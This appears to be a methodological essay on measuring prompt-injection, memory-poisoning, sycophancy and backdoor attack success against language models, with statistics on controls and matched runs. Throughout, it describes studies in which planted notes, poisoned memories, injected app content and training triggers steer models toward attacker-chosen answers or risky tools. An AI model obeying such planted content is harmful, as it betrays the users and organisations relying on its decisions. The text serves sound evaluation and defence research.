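The original advantage is the sum of a large effect of naming and a smaller effect of timing in the other direction. The timing effect reversed in three of the five tested combinations of model and format. With Qwen3-4B, early objections still did better, by 20.2 points on multiple choice and by a statistically insignificant 5.7 points on free responses. SycEval's published gap pools all four levels and comes from other models, so these figures don't show how much of that gap is due to naming.

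Suppose a tester compares an urgent note from a manager asking for approval with a calm note from a colleague asking for nothing in particular. If the manager's note produces more approvals, the tester may conclude that urgency or rank influenced the assistant, when the difference could be entirely due to the manager's note naming *approve*.

### Keeping everything else the same

The position of inserted text can matter as much as its wording. Khan and P found that one short injected sentence succeeded against released Laya on 51% of items when placed at the end of the text, and on 35% when placed at the start. A placebo at the start is therefore a poor control for an attack at the end.

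Instructions that have nothing to do with the attack should also stay in the same place across conditions. Many tests tell the model to reply with a single letter so that software can score the answer. When Gupta and colleagues moved such an instruction from the user's objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in more often, by 19.0 points, and Qwen3-4B less often, by 7.8 points, on the same 36 questions. The wording also changed slightly, and the difference between the models is not statistically significant after the strictest correction for the number of tests they ran. When they then moved an instruction without rewording it, in the free-response format, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 5.1 points less often, while any effect on Qwen3-4B was within the margin they had set in advance as too small to matter.

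Hao and colleagues show how hard it is to vary only one thing between conditions. They gave each model a question, a correct answer presented as the model's own earlier answer, and a message from another agent supporting a fixed wrong answer. The message took four forms, with 500 cases for each. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
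|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer with generic text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer with plausible wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Wrong reasoning about the question beat generic text on all three models. Generic text beat the plain claim by 13.4 points on GPT-4o, did worse than it by 12.0 points on DeepSeek, and made little difference on Qwen. A placebo tested on one model may therefore have quite a different effect on another.

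The generic text is also about 130 tokens (word fragments) longer than the claim, and the wrong reasoning is about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so the difference in results between those last two may be due partly to length as well as to the argument. All four messages name the wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of naming it. The experimenters drew the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of giving in. This probably explains some of its higher rates, so comparisons within a column are safer than those across a row.

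### When the added material is hard

Some attacks give the model extra work, so a short harmless note is too easy a control for them. In *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) attacked models that predict a program's output by reading its code. The attacker inserts a slightly bugged version of a well-known function, such as one that finds prime numbers, and makes a later step depend on its result. A model that recognises the function and overlooks the bug will predict the wrong output. But a model might also get the output wrong because it cannot work through a prime-number function, even one without a bug.

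As a control, Bernstein and colleagues inserted the familiar functions without the bugs. They used short Python programs that the models usually handled correctly when unaltered, and ran each combination of program and inserted function ten times. On the unaltered programs, GPT-4o was right 90.8% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 92.2%. With the correct functions added, accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 93.5%. With the bugs, it fell to 8.9%, 17.1% and 24.1%.

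Adding correct functions may have lowered the models' accuracy, but even the lowest accuracy with correct functions is 53 points above the highest with buggy ones. Difficulty handling the extra code cannot explain a gap that large. However, the comparison doesn't show that the models miss the bugs because the functions are familiar, since they might miss a small bug in any code. Renaming everything in the functions to random strings did not stop the attack, which rules out recognition by name, but putting a bug of the same size in an unfamiliar function would test the effect of familiarity more directly.

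An attacker could similarly hide a false return date in a ten-page itinerary that the expense assistant reads. The right placebo would be the same itinerary with the true date.

### Pushing the other way

An opposite-target condition keeps the attack's length, tone and demand and changes only the option it promotes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, used one with agents that keep notes in memory between sessions. The attacker gets the agent to store a lasting preference for a risky tool. In most of the tests, the researchers then cleared the conversation so only the memory could affect the next task. They tested three models on two software frameworks with no stored preference, what they call a benign memory, and the malicious memory.

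The attack never succeeded in the clean or benign-memory runs. With the malicious memory, it succeeded 97.2% to 100% of the time when the aim was to make the agent pick the risky tool, but only 52.8% to 69.4% of the time when the aim was to disrupt a sequence of steps, for example by making a payment before the checks.

The prompt that Xu and colleagues give for the benign memory is the malicious instruction with the safe tool in place of the risky one, not neutral text. This control shows that it matters which tool the memory names. It is weaker evidence of whether the agent obeys its memory in general, because the agent already had orders to prefer safe tools and did so in every clean run. A memory telling the agent to use a third tool would have tested that.

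The benign memory also doesn't show what effect unrelated text would have. This hardly matters for the tool-choice attack, because distraction is unlikely to make an agent pick one particular tool almost every time. It matters more for the attack on the order of steps, where any missing or misplaced step can count as a success. A neutral memory would be a useful control there, because an agent that simply lost track of the steps would be counted as hijacked.

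A tester can also push the model towards the right answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein asked 14 models more than 42,000 factual questions with no user opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate with the correct opinion and least accurate with the incorrect one, so the models were responding to the opinion's content and not just its presence. But they scored answers only as right or wrong, which doesn't distinguish a model that adopted the incorrect opinion from one that reacted to it by giving a different wrong answer.

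The opinion's phrasing also had a large effect. When the user used "we" to present an incorrect opinion as one the model shared, average accuracy fell by 29 points to 28%. An opposite-target note should therefore differ from the attack only in the option it names.

### The fewest conditions that will do

Few tests need all five conditions. The tester can choose them as follows:

1. Write the question together with the rival explanation, such as "Does the note cause approvals because it asks for them, or because it makes the file longer?"
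2. Put the texts of the two conditions side by side and list every difference, including length, position, named options, requests to reconsider and formatting instructions.
3. For each difference that could change the decision about what to repair, either remove it or add a condition that isolates it. Ignore the rest, but report them.
4. Search the neutral and placebo texts for the lure, its synonyms and anything that describes it.
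5. Record every possible answer in every condition, and score them all in the same way.

The number of runs is the number of cases times the number of conditions, the runs per case and the models. With 200 claims, one model and five runs per claim (repeated runs show how much answers vary by chance), some common questions cost:

- How many more wrong approvals will there be if someone plants this note? Clean and attack, 2,000 runs.
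- Do long attachments cause wrong approvals by themselves? Clean and neutral, 2,000 runs.
- How much of the note's effect comes from asking for approval? Clean, placebo and attack, 3,000 runs.
- Will the assistant do whatever a note asks? Placebo, opposite target and attack, 3,000 runs.
- How much is due to length, to form and to the named option? Clean, neutral, placebo and attack, 4,000 runs.

When the cause is unclear, the clean, placebo and attack conditions are a sensible start. If the answers are about the same in the placebo and clean conditions, the neutral condition is probably unnecessary, though length and form could have opposite effects that cancel out. If the answers differ, adding the neutral condition requires another 1,000 runs, and the tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would justify them.

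A single wording of a note is weak evidence about a whole kind of attack. Khan and P tested five wordings of an order naming the attacker's option on the same fine-tuned model and found success rates from 27% to 45%. The tester can write five attack notes, each with its own matching placebo, and use each pair on a different 40 of the 200 claims. This needs no extra runs, but 40 claims per wording are too few to compare the wordings.

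The price per run may be low. Bernstein and colleagues paid about $150 for a typical experiment of at least 15,000 runs, or roughly a cent per run at 2025 prices. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $30, but an agent that makes many tool calls for each claim will cost more. To test a second attack, the company needs new attacked and placebo runs, but it can reuse the clean ones if the model, the prompt and the claims stay the same.

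## Subtracting the clean rate

In counts that are again invented, the expense assistant approves 90 of the 200 late claims with the note and 60 without it. Those totals don't show how many claims it approved both times. To find out, the tester compares the two answers for each claim and counts the changes in each direction.

| Clean answer | Lure with note | Correct with note | Other error with note | Total |
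|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lure | 48 | 9 | 3 | 60 |
| Correct | 32 | 73 | 15 | 120 |
| Other error | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 84 | 26 | 200 |

A correct answer rejects the claim for being late. Ten of the 130 clean rejections gave some other reason, such as a missing receipt, so they count as other errors along with the ten escalations. With the note, the other errors are 14 rejections for the wrong reason and 12 escalations.

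Adding the note changed the assistant's answer to approval on 42 claims. In the clean run, it had handled 32 of these correctly and made a different error on the other ten. Another 12 claims went from approval to a different answer, so the net rise in approvals was 30.

### Seven measures from the same runs

A tester can compute at least seven measures from these counts. In the formulas, L1 is the lure rate under attack and L0 is the clean lure rate.

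| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive lure rate | L1 = 90/200 | 45% | How often does the assistant give the lure under attack? |
| Net effect | L1 − L0 = 30/200 | 15 points | How many more lures are there per 100 cases? |
| Gross flip rate | 42/200 | 21% | How often does the lure appear only in the attacked run? |
| Abbott's correction | (L1 − L0)/(1 − L0) = 30/140 | 21.4% | How large is the net rise, relative to the cases that could still become lures? |
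| Lures among clean-correct items | 32/120 | 26.7% | How often does a right answer become the lure? |
| Lures among clean non-lure items | 42/140 | 30% | How often does any other answer become the lure? |
| Attributable share | (L1 − L0)/L1 = 30/90 | 33.3% | What share of the attacked lures is due to the attack, if it never turns the model away from the lure? |

Someone who publishes just one of these as "the attack success rate" can choose anything from 15 to 45 without misreporting a single run.

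The net effect is the gross flip rate minus the rate of flips away from the lure, which here is 21 − 6 = 15 points. The 12 flips away from the lure also explain why 30% of the items with a non-lure answer in the clean run switched to the lure, while Abbott's correction gives only 21.4%. The gross flip rate (21%) and Abbott's correction (21.4%) are close in this example only by coincidence.

Matching the runs also makes the estimate of the net effect more precise. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where b is the number of flips to the lure, c is the number of flips away from it, and n is the number of cases. Here that is 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 22 points. If the tester treated the two sets of runs as unrelated, the standard error would be 4.8 points. Both calculations assume that the claims are independent, so they overstate the precision if the tester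 wrote all 200 from a handful of templates.

### From insecticides to text classifiers

For a century, entomologists have corrected for a clean rate, the share of insects that would die without the insecticide. Abbott introduced the correction, now named after him, in *A Method of Computing the Effectiveness of an Insecticide* (1925). Suppose 30% of the untreated insects die and 45% of the treated ones. Of every 100 insects, 70 would have survived without treatment and 55 survive with it, so the insecticide killed 15 of those 70, or 21.4%. IRAC, the insecticide industry's committee on resistance, still calls for this correction in its test methods.

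Abbott's correction divides the net effect by the share of claims the model doesn't approve without the attack, which helps when clean rates differ. An attack that raises approvals from 90% to 95% has a net effect of 5 points, and one that raises them from 10% to 55% has a net effect of 45 points, but the corrected figure is 50% for both. This figure is unstable when the clean rate is high. In a test of 200 claims with a clean rate of 90%, only 20 claims could still become approvals, so each one moves the corrected figure by 5 points.

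Abbott's correction gives the share of would-be survivors that the insecticide killed, provided that the insecticide saves no insect that would otherwise have died. This condition is easy to accept for a poison, but less so for a note, which might make the assistant suspicious enough to escalate a claim it would otherwise have approved.

Researchers on backdoor attacks have also proposed a subtraction. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with some of a model's training examples so that the model gives a chosen label whenever the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be an inserted word or, less conspicuously, a style or sentence structure. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, asked how much of the reported success was due to the trigger. They trained one text classifier on poisoned data and another on clean data, then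 gave both the same test texts containing the trigger. The table shows how often each version of BERT, a small language model, gave the attacker's label.

| Trigger and test texts | Clean-trained | Poisoned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic style, hate speech | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 |
| Poetic style, film reviews | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 |
| Sentence structure, film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
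| Sentence structure, offensive language | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 |
| Inserted trigger, film reviews | 8.9% | 100.0% | 91.1 |

All five attacks have high ordinary success rates, but rewriting hate speech as poetry misled a classifier that had never learned the trigger almost as often as one that had. Shen and colleagues therefore proposed the attack success rate difference (ASRD), the absolute difference between an attack's success rates against the two models on the triggered texts.

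They found two reasons for the high rates for clean-trained models. Some rewritten texts were unlike anything in the training data, including 21.1% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry. Sometimes rewriting also changed a text's meaning so that the attacker's label became correct, much as *approve* is correct under one reading of the expense rule.

ASRD compares a tampered model with an untampered one on the same altered text, while the net effect compares one model's results with and without the altered text. ASRD is therefore closer to the comparison of attack and placebo, because it cancels out whatever the altered text does by itself. A rewrite that misleads an untampered classifier may still be a real attack, but it isn't a backdoor. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing attacks that claim this kind of success with other methods that alter only the input.

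Anyone who adapts ASRD should drop the absolute value, because it gives the same 15-point score to a note that cuts approvals from 45% to 30% as to one that raises them from 30% to 45%.

Shen and colleagues also say that an attack's power is significantly overestimated if the clean-trained rate is more than a quarter of the poisoned rate. For the expense assistant, the clean rate is two-thirds of the attacked rate. Shen and colleagues' proposal has not replaced the ordinary formula. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines the success rate as the share of triggered samples that receive the attacker's label, counting only samples whose true class is different. These include samples that the classifier would have given that label even without the trigger. Under this definition, all 200 expense claims would count, and the success rate would be 45%.

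### How many approvals the note caused

Suppose the company discovers that someone has planted the note in 200 late claims like these, and the assistant has approved 90 of them. The company wants to know how many of those 90 the assistant would have rejected or escalated without the note. This is the attributable share again, but the formula in the table gives only its minimum.

In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Tian and Pearl worked out what one can infer about such a share from two rates. They call it the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Here the cause is the note and the effect is an approval, so it is the share of the 90 approvals that are captures.

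The limits follow from counting. Let *a* be the number of claims that the assistant would approve with or without the note. Then 90 − *a* approvals are captures, and the note turns 60 − *a* claims away from approval. Since *a* cannot be more than 60, there are at least 30 captures. It can be as low as zero, because 90 and 60 different claims fit easily into 200, so there may be as many as 90. The general formula is:

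max(0, L1 − L0)/L1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(L1, 1 − L0)/L1

For the expense assistant, the limits are 33.3% and 100%. The table sets the two extremes beside the counts from the matched runs.

| | Fewest captures | Matched runs | Most captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved either way | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| Approved only with the note | 30 | 42 | 90 |
| Approved only without the note | 0 | 12 | 60 |
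| Approved neither way | 110 | 98 | 50 |
| Captures among all claims | 15% | 21% | 45% |
| Captures among clean non-lures | 21.4% | 30% | 64.3% |
| Captures among attacked lures | 33.3% | 46.7% | 100% |

Every column has a clean rate of 30% and an attacked rate of 45%, so we cannot tell from those two rates which column is true. Testing 20,000 claims instead of 200 would measure both rates more precisely but would not narrow the range. Tian and Pearl prove that no tighter limits exist without further assumptions or data.

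The matched column is an estimate and not a direct observation of capture, since some of its flips may come from sampling.

If the note never turns the assistant away from *approve*, the share is exactly 33.3%. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. Tian and Pearl give inequalities that can reveal when the assumption is violated. When the tester controls who gets the note, though, the inequalities only require that the attack not lower the lure rate. The column with the most captures passes this test even though it contains 60 reversals.

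There is some evidence that added text can correct a model's errors as well as cause them. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models outdated documents supporting answers that had once been correct. For questions on law, software and platform policy, they compared the document alone with the document plus an instruction to follow it. The instruction changed 28 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right; for Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 23 and 6. Both models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. On medical questions, with a plainer heading on the document, a similar instruction changed 19 answers from right to wrong on each model and none from wrong to right. The assumption that an attack never prevents an error may therefore hold for one kind of question and fail for another.

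The lower limit can be useful without that assumption. Courts have often held someone responsible only if the rate of harm with exposure was more than double the rate without it. Tian and Pearl show that doubling the rate puts the lower limit at 50%, so if the rate more than doubles and nothing else explains the difference, the exposure more likely than not caused the harm. The expense assistant's rate rises by only half, which falls short of that standard. If the company rewrites the rule and brings the clean rate down to 5%, any attacked rate above 10% will meet it.

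High rates also narrow the range. In LongPIBench's code-review task, the authority attack raised GPT-4o's approvals from 27% to 89% of the 100 changes. The attack therefore caused at least 62 of the 89 approvals, and at most 73, because the model had approved the other 27 changes without it. That is between 70% and 82% of the approvals, even if the attack also stopped the model from approving some changes.

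*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from covariates, which are measured characteristics of the cases. Suppose 50 of the 200 expense claims come from long trips, and the assistant approves 45 of these both with and without the note. Of the other 150, it approves 15 without the note and 45 with it. At most five long-trip claims can be captures, because the assistant approved the rest without the note. At most 45 of the other claims can be captures. This lowers the upper limit from 90 captures to 50, or from 100% of the approvals with the note to 56%. The tester should group the claims by something the note cannot affect, such as trip length, and not by how the assistant responded to the attack.

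All these limits assume that the tester decides which runs contain the note. In the company's logs, employees decide, and those who plant notes probably have weaker claims. Suppose the assistant approved 45 of the 100 claims with notes and 810 of the 900 without, and most of the claims without notes were on time. Subtracting the 90% approval rate without notes from the 45% rate with them gives −45 points, as if notes prevented approvals, and the attributable share is −100%.

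Tian and Pearl correct this by adding a term. It is the difference between the approval rate among claims without notes and the rate if no claim had a note, divided by the share of all claims that had a note and were approved. If the assistant would have approved 30 of the noted claims without their notes, it would have approved 840 of all 1,000 claims. The extra term is then (0.90 − 0.84)/0.045, or 133%, which brings the attributable share back to 33.3% (assuming no prevention). But the company can't get the 840 from its logs. It would have to rerun the noted claims without their notes, and it might as well use those results directly.

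### Matching each attack with a clean twin

Some benchmarks build the comparison with a clean run into the definition of success. In *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026), an agent operating a phone app has to choose an item from a list, such as the cheapest hotel or the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker can change only what ordinary app content can change, such as an item's title or picture. Each attacked screen has a clean version with the same instruction, items and earlier steps. *DIBench* runs each pair ten times by default, using the same random seed for both screens, and counts a success only if the agent chooses the attacker's item on the attacked screen but not on the clean one.

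This is the gross flip rate, averaged over runs. For the expense assistant, it would be 21%. Unlike the naive rate, it doesn't count the 48 claims that the assistant approved both times as successful attacks.

But the rate also leaves out the 12 claims that moved away from approval. Because it counts only flips towards the lure, it can be positive even when the attack has no net effect. For DIBench, the choice between the gross rate and the net effect probably matters little for the strongest injections, which reach 52.2%, and more for the weakest, at 6.4%. The difference was small in Dahal and Xiong's poisoned-retrieval test, where the planted text added the target to 46 answers and removed it from three, for a gross rate of 46% and a net effect of 43 points.

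DIBench also shows why a tester may want to count flips from wrong or unfinished clean runs as well as correct ones. One agent, AppAgent with the model Qwen2.5-VL, committed to an item in 42.0% of clean runs and chose an acceptable one in 28.4%. Under the strongest attack, it committed to an item in 72.4% of runs, and the attack success rate was 45.8%. If each clean screen carries the same weight in both figures, at least 17 points of that success rate came from runs whose matching clean run was wrong or unfinished. A measure restricted to cases where the clean run was correct would exclude these successes, though the attacker presumably doesn't care whether the agent would otherwise have bought the wrong item or nothing.

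In the same test, acceptable choices rose to 46.9%. This may be partly because any item is acceptable in some tasks, so an agent can satisfy both the user and the attacker. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the attack improved the agent.

### Counting only the answers that were right

Other benchmarks, including MisleadQA, keep only the items the model answered correctly in the clean run. Ahmed and colleagues also do this, and they count any wrong answer as a failure. By their formula, the expense assistant would score (32 + 15)/120, or 39.2%, compared with 26.7% if only approvals count. The two rates can be close in practice, as in one of their tests, where 33 of Qwen2.5-7B's 36 failures were the outdated answer.

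Restricting the denominator to questions a model answered correctly without the attack prevents old errors from counting as new ones, but each model is then scored on a different set of questions. Llama-3.1-70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 51. When given an outdated document and told to follow it, Llama failed on 91% of its 64 questions and Qwen failed on 76% of its 51. The larger model looks more vulnerable, but its score covers at least 13 questions that the smaller model's score leaves out.

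An invented comparison shows how this can mislead. Suppose a second expense assistant handles only 60 claims correctly in clean runs, all of them easy, and the note turns nine of these into approvals. Its rate is 15%, below the first assistant's 26.7%. But on the same 60 claims, the note turns only six of the first assistant's answers into approvals, or 10%. The first assistant has the worse overall rate because it also gets 60 harder claims right in clean runs, and the note turns 26 of those into approvals.

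Ahmed and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. They repeated the comparison on the 36 items that both versions of Qwen and Llama had answered correctly without a document. The difference between the Qwen versions was no longer significant (56% and 47%, p = 0.58), and the difference between the Llama versions reversed direction (61% and 39%, p = 0.02). Ahmed and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory and draw no conclusion about the effect of the extra training.

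Comparing models only on items they all get right is fairer, but 36 items is a small sample, and those items are likely to be easy. Adding one weak model would shrink the set for all the others. The approach works better for comparing several versions of an attack on the same model. Ahmed and colleagues used 53 medical questions to compare four levels of pressure on Llama-3.1-8B, from a plain document to an explicit order to follow it, and the failure rate rose from 30% to 66%.

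Leaving out the questions a model gets wrong without an attack matters less as models become more accurate. Without a document, GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject. When given one, it failed on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had got right, so leaving out its few clean errors hardly affects the result.

### What to report

For most purposes, the main result should be the net effect, reported with the two rates used to calculate it. The net effect estimates how many wrong answers the attack adds, which a company needs to know before paying for a defence. Readers can also calculate Abbott's correction and the limits on attribution from the two rates, but not from the net effect alone.

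The argument against making the net effect the main result is that it can make a bad assistant look robust. If the assistant already approves 90% of late claims without the note, the net effect can be at most 10 points. The net effect can also be zero when the note causes 30 claims to be approved and 30 others to be rejected, even though it has changed 60 decisions.

Other purposes call for other measures.

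| Purpose | Measure | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate total losses if every claim carries a note | Naive lure rate | Includes losses that would occur anyway |
| Compare attacks on tasks with different clean rates | Abbott's correction | Assumes no prevention, and is unstable when the clean rate is high |
| Find individual cases to inspect | Gross flip rate, with a list of the flips | Ignores reversals and includes chance changes |
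| Test whether a model defends answers it gets right | Lures among clean-correct items | Uses different items for each model, and misses attacks on other wrong answers |
| Measure how often the attacker wins a case not already won | Lures among clean non-lure items | Also uses different items for each model, and mixes right answers with errors |
| Estimate how many past lures an attack caused | Attributable share, as a range | May be too wide to use, and does not identify which lures they were |

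If one model answers many more questions correctly than another, the tester should report the clean-correct rate twice, once on the questions each model answered correctly and once on the questions both answered correctly. If the two versions lead to different conclusions, as they did for Llama in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, the tester should not rank the models by this rate.

The full table of clean and attacked answers has only nine numbers, and the reader can compute all seven measures from it. For the expense assistant, the tester could publish the table with a summary such as "The note raised wrongful approvals from 30% to 45%, a net effect of 15 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 22). Between a third and all of the wrongful approvals under attack were due to the note."

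## Measuring how often answers change without an attack

When the tester added the note, the expense assistant changed its answer to *approve* on 42 of the 200 claims. Some of these changes may not be captures, because a model that samples its answers can change its decision between two runs of exactly the same file. One clean run and one attacked run don't show which changes would have happened without the note.

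Suppose the note has no effect, and the assistant approves each claim with probability 0.3 on every run, regardless of what it answered before. A claim looks like a flip to the lure if the clean run gives some other answer (probability 0.7) and the attacked run gives the lure (probability 0.3). We would expect this on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of claims, or 42 of the 200. A useless note would therefore produce the same gross flip rate as the note in the running example.

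Counting the changes in the other direction shows whether the note is useless. If it were, as many claims would move away from approval as toward it, 42 each way, and the net effect would be zero. In the running example, only 12 moved away from approval.

A claim with lure probability p flips to the lure by chance with probability p(1 − p), and away from it with the same probability. If the clean lure rate is 30%, the average of p(1 − p) can be anything from zero, if the assistant approves the same 60 claims every time, to 21%, if every claim has a lure probability of 30%. Anyone using a benchmark such as DIBench, which counts flips in one direction only, needs to measure where the model falls in this range.

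### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the changes are too lopsided to be chance. If the note makes no difference, a claim that changes is as likely to change one way as the other. The test therefore ignores the 146 claims that stayed on the same side and asks how often 54 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 42 to 12. With b flips to the lure and c flips away from it, the statistic is

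(b − c)²/(b + c) = 30²/54 = 16.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The exact probability of a split this uneven arising by chance is about 0.00005, so the note almost certainly raises approvals. The useless note has 42 flips each way, so its statistic is zero.

The test doesn't show how many of the 42 flips the note caused. The table gives three invented explanations that each predict 42 flips to approval and 12 away from it.

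| Explanation | Clean approvals: always / half the time / never | What the note does | Expected flips each way between two clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are fixed | 60 / 0 / 140 claims | Wins 42 claims and loses 12 | 0 |
| The note works on firm claims | 36 / 48 / 116 claims | Wins 30 of the 116 | 12 |
| The note works on borderline claims | 12 / 96 / 92 claims | Raises the 96 to three-quarters and wins 6 of the 92 | 24 |

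A second clean run can distinguish these. The 12 reverse flips can't be used instead, because the attack can change their number too. In the last row, two clean runs would produce 24 flips away from approval, but the attacked run produces only 12 because the note keeps many borderline claims at *approve*.

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) published enough counts in *AdvSim2Real* to make this comparison on a real attack. They trained a small web agent to fill in forms on simulated pages, where an attacker could insert one instruction per task. They ran seven versions of the agent on 150 tasks, three times without an attacker and three times against each of three attackers, and a language-model judge decided whether the agent had completed the task. That gave 9,449 pairs of clean and attacked runs. In 29.1% of pairs, the agent completed the task in the clean run but failed under attack,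 and in 5.5% it did the reverse, so the attacks raised the failure rate by a net 23.6 percentage points. These figures measure task failure, not whether the agent fell for a particular lure.

Hashmi and colleagues say that the 5.5% measures variation between runs, but their clean runs suggest that it slightly understates that variation. The untrained agent completed 95 tasks in all three clean runs, 22 in none, and the other 33 in one or two. So between two clean runs, an average of 7.3% of tasks went from good to bad and 7.3% went from bad to good. For the final version, the figure was 6.0% in each direction. The attackers also chose to inject nothing in about a quarter of the attacked runs, so some of the 29.1% comes from pairs in which neither run contained injected text.

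### Sharing a random seed

DIBench and *AdvSim2Real* both pair runs that share a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws the software uses to pick each token. Sharing a seed would help a lot if the whole answer depended on one draw. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the assistant approves a claim if the number is below 0.30 in the clean run or below 0.45 in the attacked run. With the same draw in both runs, 15% of claims move to approval and none move away. With separate draws, 31.5% move to approval and 16.5% move away. The net effect is 15 percentage points in both cases, but the gross flip rate equals the net effect only when the runs share the draw.

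An assistant that writes out its reasoning makes hundreds of random draws. The note changes the probabilities from the beginning, and once the two texts differ by a word, the same random numbers are applied to different possible continuations. The runs may then be almost as unrelated as runs with different seeds. *AdvSim2Real* shared the seed between runs, yet its reverse flips were nearly as common as flips between clean runs with different seeds, so there is little sign that sharing the seed removed much of the randomness.

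The attacker's training in *AdvSim2Real* depends on a similar pairing. The attacker earns a reward when a run that succeeded without the injection fails when replayed with it. The replay has the same seed and opening steps, but not the same random state on the model's server, so the attacker can also earn a reward for a failure that happened by chance. Hashmi and colleagues could estimate how often this happens by replaying the runs without the injection.

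A tester can check whether a shared seed helps by running the clean files and the files with neutral text twice, once with matching seeds and once with different ones. If the answers disagree equally often both times, the seed isn't coupling the runs.

### When every rerun gives the same answer

Having a model always choose the most likely token removes sampling, so reruns on the same server may be identical, but the answers can still depend on details unrelated to the attack. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied this in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* with Agent Security Bench, a public set of 400 cases in which an agent has two ordinary tools and one planted by an attacker. When they repeated a run on the same server with the same settings, each of seven open-weight agents got the same 400 verdicts.

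They then changed only the hash seed, a number that Python uses when it stores text and that has no role in sampling tokens. This changed up to 17% of the verdicts on Llama-3.1-8B, but the model's ASR moved by at most 5 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Gemma-3-27B had the same ASR, 8.2%, under two hash seeds, although 7% of its verdicts differed between them.

The cause was the order of the tools. The benchmark stores their names in a Python set, whose order depends on the hash seed, so the attacker's tool is sometimes the first one shown to the agent and sometimes the last. In all 5,439 comparisons where two hash seeds gave a case the same tool order, the verdict was the same.

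Order also matters when models approve or block requests, a task closer to the expense assistant's job. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven models the evidence for 98 proposed actions and asked whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. Rearranging the evidence changed the decision on 17% to 91% of the proposals for six of the models and on 7% for the seventh. Repeating the same arrangement changed the decision on at most 4%. The expense tester should therefore keep the receipts in the same order in the clean and attacked runs, and repeat the comparison with other orders.

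Bounite and Iklassov call such details "content-free state", and their framework, TARE, tests whether an effect is larger than any the state could have produced. The tester runs both conditions, then runs both again with the state changed. The margin is the share of verdicts that change in one condition plus the share that change in the other. The tester attributes the effect to the attack or defence only if it exceeds the margin in both pairs of runs. Each changed verdict moves a rate by one case, so if every change shifted the difference between the rates in the same direction, that difference would move by the whole margin.

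They applied this test to a defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result. The defence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 4.5 points with one hash seed and by 1.8 with another. Changing the seed altered 59 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the margin was 103/400, or 25.8 points. The effect failed the test because both reductions were smaller than the margin. A warning wrapped around the task passed on Mistral-Nemo-12B, where it lowered the ASR by 26.2 and 25.1 points and the margin was 6.2.

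Sorting the tools by name came close to producing the worst case. The attackers' tools have names that begin with capital letters, which Python sorts ahead of the ordinary tools' lower-case names. Compared with the reverse order, sorting changed 93 of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, 84 of them in the attacker's favour, and raised the ASR by 18.8 points.

The margin test is too strict for ordinary sampling noise. If the note works on firm claims, as in the second row of the table, 24 of the 200 answers (12%) will change between two clean runs and another 24 between two attacked runs, so the margin is 24 points. The note's 15-point effect then fails the test, even though McNemar's test detects it easily. The margin test is better kept for choices that somebody made once in the code, or could have made to get a favourable result.

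TARE's other method averages over the state. The tester draws a random key, and the software uses it to shuffle the tools separately for each case. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed no longer changed any verdict for any of the seven agents. Different keys still gave different verdicts, but the tester can use several and take the mean. Over twelve keys, Llama-3.1-8B's average ASR was 38.1%, between its 29.5% with the attacker's tool last and its 48.2% with that tool first.

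Averaging over keys can reveal much smaller effects. With the same eight fresh keys in both conditions, the defence that repeats the task lowered the ASR under every key, by 4.8 points on average (adjusted p = 0.016). Bounite and Iklassov also planted an artificial 3-point effect in their data. McNemar's test on single runs detected it only 29.5% of the time, while a test on averages over six keys per condition detected it every time. They suggest using at least eight keys when the expected effect is small.

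### Rewording as a baseline

A model may also be sensitive to any edit at all. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone does not show that the model is biased by gender.

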